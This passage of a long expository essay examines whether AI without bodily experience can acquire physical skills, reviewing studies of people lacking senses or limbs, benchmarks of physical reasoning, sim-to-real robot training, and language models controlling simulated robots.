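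People born without arms allow a similar test for movement. Some psychologists have argued that we recognise an action by silently imitating it. If so, someone who has never had arms should struggle to recognise other people's arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms with 27 people who had typical limbs. They showed everyone an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, first in a clip a third of a second long, which they then lengthened in 13 steps. Both groups needed to see about the same amount to recognise the actions, with medians of 4.3 steps for the people without typical arms and 4.7 for the others.

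The groups differed in a second test, which showed the actor only as 12 moving dots marking his main joints. The seven participants with legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 in the comparison group. For actions that did not depend on the arms, the medians were 18 and 17. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when they were shown as ordinary film. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier study of five people that experience of movement was unnecessary even for recognising actions from the dots, but they revised that view after testing three more people.

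In a related experiment, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (*Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, 2020) asked people to judge whether pictures showed left or right hands. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later.

Watching is therefore enough to recognise a familiar action when the view is clear, and having done something similar helps when the view is poor. The view is often poor in physical work, because a hand is in the way or a part is half hidden inside a machine. A system that had only watched might follow a repair on a clean workbench but lose track of it inside an engine, which would make it worse at noticing errors even if someone else did the repair.

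None of these people closely resembles a language model. Someone born blind has touched fruit, climbed stairs and bumped into furniture, and can ask a friend what she means by "glossy". Most of the participants without typical arms had legs, and several had hands or fingers. Evidence about people who lack one sense doesn't establish what a system that lacks all of them could learn. But it does rule out the strict view that nobody can reason about a physical property without having experienced it.

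### Comparing models with people, word by word

The most thorough comparison between people and models is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It uses about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated in two surveys. Some questions were about emotion or imagery, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about the senses and the body, such as how much people experience "flower" through smell or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

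People also disagree with each other about such questions, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. On the seven scales that did not ask directly about the senses or movement, the model's agreement was no lower in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

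GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and they matched people better on scales related to vision. The project's first version, which Xu, Peng and colleagues published in 2023 as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives correlations for the two OpenAI models, where 1 means that model and people rank the words identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated:

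| What the scale measures | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How easy a word is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot or leg actions | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The more closely a scale was related to vision in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve over GPT-3.5 on it. This pattern was weaker when Xu and colleagues used a scale less related to vision as the reference point. The pattern is good circumstantial evidence that pictures helped, but they may not explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not published.

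A commentary on the work, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), supports using models to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. The ratings are less useful for deciding what a model could do. A model could misjudge how far people experience "flower" with their torso and still know how to repot a geranium. Accurate ratings would not prove much either. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's own, although the training gave it no new contact with flowers. All four models in the comparison are also several generations old.

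Before studies of this kind, researchers mostly compared text-only models with systems that had some link to the world, or looked inside the models for traces of such a link. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a 2023 review, explains that if grounded and ungrounded systems represent a concept in the same way, there is little reason to say that grounding matters to it. In the same year, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal numbers of Llama 2, a model that had learned from text, though a map of this sort gives no guidance on physical tasks such as moving a wardrobe round a landing.

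### Questions about physical situations

Tests with right and wrong answers are closer to what a planner needs. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published an early one, PIQA, in 2020. Each item gives an everyday goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white, and two methods, only one of which works. People chose correctly on about 95 per cent of items, and the best model at the time did so on about 77 per cent.

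Newer tests use video. For the 2025 conference paper *Thinking in Space*, Jihan Yang and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. The questions include how far the sofa is from the stove and which way to turn to reach the door. People scored 79 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45 per cent. People's lead was much smaller on questions that required a measurement than on questions about layout.

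IntPhys 2, a 2025 test from researchers at Meta, uses a method from research on infants. Its short scenes show an object behaving normally or doing something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen or passing through a wall. People were almost always right about which scenes were possible, while most models did about as well as random guessing. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Zhongang Cai and colleagues independently evaluated it and found that it was the strongest model at the time on spatial questions but still worse than people on many of them. OpenAI and Google have released several newer models since, so these gaps may have narrowed or closed.

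Even an up-to-date score would be hard to interpret. PIQA's questions draw on Instructables, a website of home-made projects, so a model that had read the site might remember the trick with the egg without being able to work it out. Tests that use video have a similar problem. Most dishwashers are about the same height, so a model can estimate the height of one without looking. In 2025, Ellis Brown and colleagues, including some of the people behind *Thinking in Space*, measured how much such guessing can contribute. They trained a model on the written questions and answers from part of a test, then tried it on the rest, withholding the pictures throughout. The model did well enough on several popular tests, including *Thinking in Space*, to show that many questions could be answered without seeing anything. The team then produced a revised version of *Thinking in Space* with fewer such questions.

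Questions about unfamiliar arrangements are more informative, especially when asked in pairs that differ in one physical detail. Suppose a ladder leans against a wall, first on a dry floor and then on the same floor after someone has spilled oil. A model that recommends the same angle for both has probably recalled a rule of thumb. The examiner should also set up the scene and see what happens, because an answer key written from intuition may contain mistakes.

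The larger difficulty is that a system, like the well-read welder, may describe a job correctly without being able to do it. People can also do things that they describe wrongly. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball as it shot out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball would travel straight. Presumably most of them could catch a ball. A score on a written physics test, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about physical skill. It is better evidence about planning, because a plan is itself a description that somebody else will carry out. Tests of laboratory troubleshooting call for this kind of description, but experiments with beginners are needed to find out whether the answers help people at the bench.

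### Tightening a bolt

The ordinary job of tightening an eight-millimetre steel bolt of common strength shows how these sources of knowledge fit together. The bolt must be tight enough to keep the joint from working loose, but not so tight that the thread strips or the metal gives way.

The manual states the torque, which is the turning force on the spanner, say 25 newton-metres on a dry thread. Engineers estimate the resulting tension in the bolt from a simple formula:

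tension = torque ÷ (K × diameter)

K accounts for friction and is about 0.2 for dry steel and 0.15 for oiled steel. With a dry thread, the tension is 25 ÷ (0.2 × 0.008), or about 15,600 newtons. With oil, the same torque produces about 20,800 newtons, close to the limit of about 21,000 that this bolt can take without permanent stretching. A careful reader can work out from this that a few drops of oil use up nearly all the safety margin. A language model can do the same from text alone, even when the manual doesn't mention oil. It can also learn that a thread cut into soft aluminium will tear at a lower torque.

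A video shows details that the writer of the manual may not have thought worth including. An experienced fitter starts the bolt with her fingers, perhaps turning it backwards first until the threads line up. If the bolt leans, she takes it out and starts again, and she uses a spanner only when the head is nearly down. All this is visible, and someone could have written it down. But the video doesn't show how hard she is pushing, and a thread with a little grit in it can look exactly like one that runs freely.

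She knows the rest by feel. Stiffness in the first few turns means the threads have crossed. Near the end, the resistance should climb steadily, and if it stops climbing while the bolt keeps turning, the metal has begun to yield. A beginner can learn from those two sentences what to look for, but not how stiff is too stiff with this spanner and this housing. The beginner has a fraction of a second in which to stop, and most people learn to judge the stiffness by ruining a few bolts.

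A machine may not have to learn the feel of a tightening bolt the way a fitter does. A torque wrench that clicks at a set value replaces part of the fitter's judgement with a spring. Some factory tools record torque and angle as the bolt turns, and stop when the torque no longer rises as steeply as it should. Software can then use these measurements instead of what a fitter feels in the wrist, provided that someone has fitted the sensor and the controller reacts quickly enough. For an unfamiliar joint, engineers still choose the stopping point by tightening sample bolts until some of them fail.

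## Training in simulation and moving the skill to a real machine

A fitter learns when a bolt is too stiff to keep turning by ruining a few. A computer can simulate millions of these mistakes at almost no cost, so many roboticists train a policy in a simulator before it controls a machine. Their results directly test the claim about motor practice.

### From simulator to machine

Engineers begin with a simulator, a program that uses the position and speed of every part and the robot's next command to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later. The simulator uses equations from textbook mechanics, with values such as the mass of each link and the friction in each joint taken from data sheets and measurements.

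The engineers then define a reward, which is a score for each step of an attempt. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. At each step, their program gave points in proportion to how much closer the block had come to that orientation. It added 5 points for reaching the orientation and subtracted 20 for dropping the block. The policy learned from these scores without being shown how to hold anything.

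The policy network learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It starts with random settings, so its first movements are useless. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the settings slightly to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. This can take millions of steps, which would wear out most robots, but a modern simulator can run thousands of simulated robots at once on graphics chips.

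A policy trained in a single fixed simulator tends to exploit that simulator's mistakes. If simulated feet grip the floor a little too well, for example, the policy may learn a gait that needs the extra grip. Engineers therefore vary the physics between attempts, so that a gait that depends on one particular mistake won't work reliably.

Finally, they run the policy on the real machine and compare its score with the simulated one. The drop in score is the simulation-to-reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call it the "performance gap" and distinguish it from the mismatch between the simulator and the world, because a robust policy can perform well even if the simulator is crude. In their procedure for successful transfer, engineers also adjust the simulator after the real test and train again, a step that videos of robots rarely show. Each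 round brings in some physical experience, so the number of rounds matters.

### A block on a table

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a block 17 cm across a table with one push. Once the arm lets go, friction slows the block at a steady rate, and the distance it travels is

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × friction × 9.81)

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. If the friction coefficient is 0.30, a push at 1 m/s sends the block 17.0 cm. An engineer who has measured 0.30 can fix that push in advance. But if the table has been polished since then and the coefficient is now 0.25, the same push sends the block 20.4 cm, which is 3.4 cm too far.

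Suppose the policy trains in a simulator where the coefficient is 0.25 in half the attempts and 0.30 in the other half, and the reward falls with the square of the miss. The best single push is then about 0.95 m/s, which leaves the block 1.7 cm short on the rougher table and 1.4 cm too far on the smoother one. Training on both surfaces halves the worst miss, but the policy no longer stops the block exactly on target on either.

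This method is called domain randomisation. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, state its objective, which is to find the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[μ ~ ρ] E[τ ~ p(τ | π, μ)] Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

- μ is one complete collection of simulator settings, such as masses, frictions and delays. In the block example it is just the friction coefficient.
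- ρ is the distribution from which the program draws the settings, here 0.25 or 0.30 with equal chances.
- τ is one attempt from start to finish, the whole sequence of situations and actions. The probability of each possible attempt, p(τ | π, μ), depends on the policy and the settings.
- sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the policy takes, and r is the reward for that step. The sum Σₜ runs over all the steps of the attempt.
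- E means the average. The inner one covers everything that might happen under one collection of settings, and the outer one covers all the settings.

The formula does not include the real table. Engineers hope that the table's friction falls within the range they chose for the simulation, or close enough to it that the policy still works.

Looking at the result and pushing again reduces the error far more than any choice of range. Suppose the arm still plans its pushes with a coefficient of 0.30, which is too high for the smoother table. Every slide is then 20 per cent longer than planned. The first push sends the block 3.4 cm too far. The push back moves it 4.1 cm instead of 3.4 cm, leaving an error of 0.7 cm, and the next correction leaves less than 2 mm. These corrections remove almost all the error even though the arm is still using the wrong coefficient. A policy with a memory can do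 better still, because it can work out from a 20.4 cm slide after a push at 1 m/s that the coefficient is 0.25, and allow for this in the second push.

None of this helps if the table ends at 19 cm.

Peng and colleagues ran a real version of this task, in which an arm pushed a puck to within 7 cm of a random target. They varied 95 settings in simulation and did little to match the simulator to the arm. They also trained versions with some of the variation removed, and versions whose network had no memory of earlier steps:

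| Policy | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, all settings varied | 89% | 28 |
| With memory, puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| With memory, time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| With memory, no sensor noise added | 25% | 12 |
| Without memory, all settings varied | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory, nothing varied | 0% | 10 |

The best policy had never practised on the real arm, but it did almost as well there as in simulation, where it succeeded 91 per cent of the time. It still succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts when Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. The samples are small, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be luck. Delays and sensor noise also seem to have mattered at least as much as friction.

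### Hands

Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used the same approach on a five-fingered hand with 24 joints, which is much harder to control. Learning to turn the block took about three years of simulated experience with fixed physics and about a hundred years with everything varied. Their computers simulated the hundred years in roughly 50 hours.

"Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation" counted how many requested orientations the hand reached in a row before it dropped the block, got stuck or reached the limit of 50. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without any variation in the simulation had a median of 0 on the real hand. The variation made the skill work on the real hand, though still much less reliably than in simulation.

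The real hand sometimes failed because the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. With an eight-sided prism, the median fell to 5, and with a ball the hand never managed more than a few turns in a row, perhaps because Andrychowicz and colleagues had not varied any of the simulation's settings for rolling. They also did not use the hand's touch sensors, because the readings depended on things like air pressure and temperature that would have been hard to simulate. The hand turned the block using only camera measurements of the positions of its fingertips and the block.

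The OpenAI team then moved on to a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) started training in one simulated world and had the program automatically widen the range of a setting whenever the policy performed well at the edge of that range. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves.

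The test used one hard scramble that required 26 quarter-turns of a face, about as many as any scramble can need. With a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angle of each face, the hand solved the scramble in two trials out of ten. It got at least halfway in six of the ten, which is equivalent to solving an easier scramble of 15 quarter-turns. When the system had to estimate the angles from cameras, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. Because there were only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of full solves with sensors is wide, from about 3 to 56 per cent.

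In the same paper, Akkaya and colleagues also reran the 2018 block policy, unchanged, after modifying the hand, for instance by adding rubber to the fingertips, and rebuilding the cage around it. The median fell from 13 to 2. A trained network therefore may not work on every machine it is copied to, since even upgrading the same hand may change it enough to spoil the skill. Policies trained on the wider, automatically chosen ranges did much better on the modified equipment, with the best reaching a median of 42.

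These policies also adjust while they run. Their networks have a memory, and Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from its contents after five seconds of simulated handling whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with 80 per cent accuracy. In simulation, the Rubik's Cube policy turned the whole cube over faster as a trial went on. When the team disabled a joint, the policy slowed down and then partly recovered. The real hand could still make some moves with a rubber glove on or with several fingers tied together, though the team did not count how many. Such adjustment counts as physical experience, but it takes seconds, and the objection was about something closer to an apprenticeship.

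Training has since become much faster. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes training a policy to turn a block in a robot hand in two and a half days on eight graphics chips, compared with weeks or months for the earlier work. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation is still the usual method for turning objects in the hand and for skills that depend on force, because these movements are hard for a person to demonstrate. The survey credits one recent system with being the first to follow a commanded grip force on real hardware after training only in simulation. Controlling grip force in this way is close to what a fitter does with a bolt. The system depended on a fast simulation of touch and on calibration measurements of how the motors' current relates to their torque.

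### Flying and walking

A drone called Swift beat three human champions at racing through a course of seven gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that it won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Its policy trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

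That policy then flew the real course while a motion-capture system supplied its exact position. The team recorded three flights, about 50 seconds in all, and used them to measure how the real drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy a little more. After this, the drone could race using only its onboard camera and motion sensors.

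The fifty-second figure leaves out some of the physical experience involved, though it is still very little practice compared with the week the human pilots had on the same course. Kaufmann and colleagues had also fitted the simulator's model of air resistance to measurements from real flights on that track, and had taken its battery and motor models from logs of real hardware. They did not vary the drone's dynamics in training. For a drone flying at its limits, accurate measurements of that drone were more useful than training on a wide range of simulated variations. In separate simulated tests, a policy that relied on such variation, known as domain randomisation, couldn't finish a lap once the simulation used realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors.

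Swift's skill was also narrow. It had not trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot carries on if the drone still flies. Its vision could fail if the lighting changed. In eight of its ten losses, it collided with a gate or the opponent.

Legged robots have to cope with more varied surroundings, though usually at lower speeds. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot whose controller had trained in simulation completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time that signs recommend for people. In 2024, Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues reported that a full-sized humanoid walked outdoors with a policy trained entirely in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues count walking and fast flight among the clear successes of the method. Real measurements help here too. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, working on an earlier version of the hiking robot, recorded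 how its motors responded to commands and trained a small network to reproduce those responses in the simulator.

### When a language model sets up the training

In all these projects, human experts chose the rewards and usually the ranges for the physics, often after watching a real robot fail. These choices are one of the main ways physical experience enters the training. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to choose both the rewards and the ranges.

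GPT-4 received a description of the task, the simulator's code and an instruction to keep the robot's movements safe. It wrote several reward functions in code. The system trained a policy in simulation with each one and reported the scores to GPT-4, which revised its code. The system then changed the simulator's settings one at a time to find out how far each could change before the best policy failed. Finally, GPT-4 received these limits and proposed 16 sets of ranges within them. It gave sensible reasons for its choices, such as keeping the range for bounciness low because the task did not involve bouncing.

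A small four-legged robot walked at 1.83 m/s with the best of the 16 resulting policies, compared with 1.32 m/s with a policy from an existing human design. A robot hand using its best policy turned a cube nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as it did with the human design. The average walking speed of 1.66 m/s, still faster than the human design, is a fairer measure of what GPT-4 could do without physical feedback, because Ma and colleagues picked out the best policies only after trying all 16 on the real robot.

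In a control experiment, Ma and colleagues withheld the limits that the system had found in simulation and asked GPT-4 to propose ranges for properties such as friction from its general knowledge. Fifteen of the 16 resulting policies made the robot move so jerkily that it was dangerous, and many immediately tripped its power protection. GPT-4's general knowledge included the fact that friction matters for walking, but not how much variation this robot could tolerate when trained with this reward. A few simulated trials supplied that information, so the model needed more than what it had read, but it did not need feedback from the physical world.

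The skill had to come from a good simulator, which GPT-4 did not build. Ma and colleagues chose robots for which other researchers had already published simulation and training code and tested it on real hardware.

Their last task, which was new, required the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, which is soft and bouncy in ways the simulator could not reproduce. In the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell, the robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes and coped when someone kicked the ball or let air out. This is a counterexample to the idea that a policy can handle only what its simulator models. The robot does not need an accurate model of the ball because it senses each wobble early and can correct it.

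### Soft, wet and sticky things

A crude simulator can be good enough for a yoga ball, but folding a shirt or gutting a fish is harder than running up a hill, partly because of how the machine touches the world. A drone in flight touches only air, and the forces on it mostly change smoothly with its speed. A walking robot has two or four feet, each usually striking something stiff, and its makers know the mass and shape of every other part that matters. A hand may touch an object in a dozen places at once, and each contact can stick, slip or let go. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators save time by treating contacts as points and friction as a simple rule, and the resulting errors do the most damage in tasks that depend most on contact.

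Soft objects make this worse. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but no short list describes a crumpled shirt, and most of its folds are hidden from the camera. Most robot simulators model parts as rigid. With liquids, small differences at the start can completely change the flow, so even a perfect model would not predict a particular splash. A film of water can also change the friction of a plate from one moment to the next.

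The tasks also differ in how easily a robot can correct a mistake. A walking robot that puts a foot down 2 cm off can usually make up for it with the next step, half a second later. An arm could push the block on the table back, but it can't repair fabric it has torn or an egg it has crushed.

Domain randomisation is also limited to varying quantities that the simulator already includes. An engineer can vary the friction of a simulated spoon from that of ice to that of rubber, but if the program has no term for stickiness, the spoon will never behave as if it had syrup on it. Andrychowicz and colleagues partly got round this by adding small random forces to the block, so that the policy learned to tolerate pushes from any source. Random pushes are a reasonable substitute for many small neglected effects, but a poor one for a large effect that always acts in the same direction, such as glue.

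A simulator contains only the physics that someone has measured or thought to include. Engineers usually extend it by recording what the real machine does and training a network to predict the simulator's errors, as the makers of Swift did. Aljalbout and colleagues describe similar corrections, also based on data from hardware, for a soft air-powered arm and for friction that the original equations missed.

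### Simulators that learn from video

Researchers can train a network on recordings to predict what will happen next, instead of writing equations. Such a network, called a learned world model, could in principle learn how cloth and water behave from film, without anyone measuring either.

V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is the clearest test on real machines. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could connect commands with their results. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many short sequences of movements and chooses the sequence whose outcome is closest to the picture. It makes only the first movement, then repeats the process with a new camera image. On arms in two laboratories that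 had contributed none of the recordings, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object.

Those are good results for so few hours of robot data, and the repeated looking probably accounts for part of them. But the objects were things like cups and boxes, the movements were slow, and someone had supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. A million hours of video taught the model a lot about how things move, but it still needed the 62 hours of robot recordings to learn what its own commands would do.

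Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user or a program move around in it in real time. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind tested it with a software agent that pursued goals inside the generated worlds, not with a robot. In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3 that produces camera and laser-scanner data for rare events such as a tornado on the road. Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, so this use does not test a system without physical experience.

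A generated world only has to look right, which is a weakness when it is used to teach motor skills. Video does not show force, so a model trained on video can get force wrong, and a policy trained inside that model may learn a grip that works only in the generated world. Force and touch recordings would help, but there are far fewer of them than videos.

A world model can also learn from the robot itself. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues at Berkeley put a four-legged robot on its back and had it learn to walk with no simulator and no previous training. It built a model from its own movements, practised inside that model between movements, and was walking within an hour. The robot still needed practice on hardware, so its success does not count against the claim about motor practice, but it shows that the amount needed can be small, at least for walking.

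### Whose experience it is

The claim about motor practice is false if taken literally. Peng's arm, OpenAI's hand and the humanoid that walked outdoors all worked using policies that had never controlled a real machine during training.

A sceptic can reply that physical practice still took place, but the engineers did it. Before OpenAI got its 2018 results, people spent months adjusting the simulation by hand, trying it on the robot and adjusting it again. When the robot changed and nobody repeated that work, performance collapsed. On this view, the simulator records its makers' physical experience, so a policy trained in it is no more a brain in a vat than a newborn foal is.

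The reply is right about where the information comes from. But it gives weaker support to the conclusion that an AI on a server could not control machines well, because a measured friction coefficient can be saved in a file and easily shared. MuJoCo, the physics program used for both Peng's arm and OpenAI's hands, is now free to download, as are detailed models of many commercial robots. An AI that can write and run code could train a policy for one of those robots without having touched anything. DrEureka shows that a language model from 2023 could already do the parts that used to need an expert's judgement.

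Such an AI could not download a measurement that nobody has made. Existing measurements may be enough if the plan involves a standard robot, rigid objects and mistakes that the robot can correct, but someone has to collect data on the spot if it involves an unfamiliar machine or a material no one has modelled. The amount of data needed depends on the task. Swift needed about 50 seconds of flight on top of the earlier measurements, while OpenAI's hand was still unreliable at a hard scramble after all its simulated training. The AI would also need the machine, the sensors and usually somebody to look after them. Andrychowicz and colleagues, whose robot could not repair itself, describe broken hardware as one of their main problems.

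## Testing a language model at the controls of a robot

An AI that trains a policy in a downloaded simulator still relies on people who have handled and measured robots. A more direct test of the objection is to connect a general-purpose language model, with no training in robotics, to a robot and see what it can do with it. Results since 2025 range from complete failure to nearly perfect scores. The models have improved quickly, but much of the spread comes from differences in the control interface, so the interfaces need explaining before the scores.

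### Four ways to command a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared four control interfaces, mostly in simulation. Anthropic published the study and made six of the twelve models in it.

At the lowest level, the model sets the motor forces itself, with no other controller in between. It receives readings such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs a number for each motor. A fraction of a second later, it receives new readings that show the result and outputs new numbers.

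One level up, the model writes a controller, a short program that takes in sensor readings and returns motor commands. The computer runs this program many times a second without calling the model. After each attempt, the model rewrites the code based on what went wrong.

The model can also train a policy by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced OpenAI's block-turning hand. In this study the model wrote the reward function, designed the network and set the training schedule, with a limit of 90 minutes for simple machines and four hours for legged robots.

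At the top level, the model gives commands, and a policy made by someone else carries them out. For example, the model sets how fast a four-legged robot walks and turns, and the policy determines how each leg moves.

### Pinball and balance

The simplest tests were keeping a pendulum upright and making a one-legged hopper move. Both are textbook exercises that appear often in training data, so Berman and colleagues added their own game, TwinFlipper, in which the model uses two pinball flippers to try to keep a ball in the air. Every model did badly at it when setting the flippers' forces directly. When the models wrote a controller instead, later Claude models did better than earlier ones, mostly because they improved more between attempts. On first attempts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did about as well as most of their successors.

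The legged robots were a Unitree Go2, which has four legs and 12 joints, and a Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints. The best models wrote controllers that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. When Claude Opus 4.6 set the motor forces directly, it could keep the Go2 upright but could not make it stand up. The robot sometimes started on its back, and Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet from there. The G1 was harder to control. Newer models kept it balanced somewhat longer than older ones, but none stood it up from a collapsed position by any method they tried.

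Berman and colleagues combined the results for every body and task into one normalised score, excluding navigation with a ready-made gait. Scores ranged from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score averages very different measurements, so it is useful for ranking models, but 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview completed 39 per cent of the tasks.

### Eighty-three commands a second

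Even these modest results on legs depended on pausing the test while the model produced each command. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Models that answered without extra reasoning produced between 0.2 and 0.4 a second.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Treat a standing humanoid as a weight on top of a stick 0.7 metres long, leaning slightly and free to topple. For small angles, the lean grows like this:

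lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ 0.27)

The 0.27 is the square root of 0.7 ÷ 9.81, and cosh is a function that starts at 1, rises slowly and then grows almost exponentially. At 83 commands a second, a lean of 1 degree grows by about 0.1 per cent in the 12 milliseconds before the next command. Uncorrected, the lean reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A model that needs two and a half seconds to reply would respond after the robot had fallen.

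Berman and colleagues therefore froze the simulator while a model worked out its next motor forces or wrote its controller. The scores are an upper limit on what current models could do with a real robot of this kind, and an estimate of what they could do if they replied instantly. Since no model stood the humanoid up even with the simulator frozen, slow replies can't fully explain that failure.

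*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam, built by several American universities, that connects models to simulated robots. On 54 tasks that involved moving objects or opponents, or otherwise depended on timing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the simulator paused and 17 with it running. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Some of the most demanding simulations ran slower than real time, so the drop in real time may be larger.

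In 97 per cent of the running-clock attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled, the model wrote a program to control the robot instead of trying to react faster itself. The program usually handled the continuous sensing and correcting. It can react quickly even if the model is slow, provided the model can foresee what the program will have to deal with.

The delay hardly matters for some machines. An arm bolted to a bench stays where it is while the model computes, and Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator when they tested one. They consider it already plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm, for example in laboratory automation or light manufacturing.

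### Putting the plate on the stove

The arm worked in simulated kitchens adapted from LIBERO, a published set of 40 tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The model chose how far to move and turn the hand and whether to close the gripper, and ordinary software moved the seven joints. After every movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but it was not given the locations of the objects.

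Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of them (5.5 per cent), and several models completed none. Partial progress was more common. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grasp the right object, although it still usually failed to finish the task. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

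Berman and colleagues then tried giving the models better information. Colour-coded depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference. A cursor helped more. It was a small red X that the model could move around the image from the gripper's camera to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 in 50 attempts (6 per cent) to 16 in 50 (32 per cent). Every other model also improved a lot.

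The arm and the model were the same. The model could evidently recognise a plate and identify the stove as the place to put it, but it had not been able to judge distance from the pictures well enough to put the hand in the right place. A rangefinder can supply the distance, much as a torque wrench supplies part of what a fitter feels. This makes it harder to read the 5.5 per cent as evidence that the model lacks some deep understanding of objects.

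### Overruling a specialist

In another experiment, the language models supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained to control robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it with its own. Together they succeeded far more often than any language model did alone.

But MolmoAct did better still with no supervisor. The language models often overrode its good suggestions. Mythos Preview, the strongest of them at direct control, did so more often than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and finished fewer of the standard tasks as a result. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. With only 36 attempts per model, the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the language models were most useful on tasks that MolmoAct's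 training had not prepared it for, which is where a long physical plan would be most likely to need them.

### Getting lost in the office

Supervising a ready-made walking policy is easier, because the policy keeps the robot upright and the model only has to navigate. Berman and colleagues set eleven navigation tasks for a simulated Go2, such as finding a hidden red sphere, crossing a maze, and returning to the start from memory after all the markers had disappeared. The best configuration, Mythos Preview with the amount of reasoning left to the model, scored 54 out of 100. A compass reading helped every model, but a camera view from behind the robot didn't help the weaker ones, which seem to have been limited more by a poor sense of direction than by a poor view.

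In one open-loop task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved, without camera feedback to correct its course. Models mostly failed at first, but all of them improved with practice runs on the same hallway, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of moves rather than how to plan a route in general.

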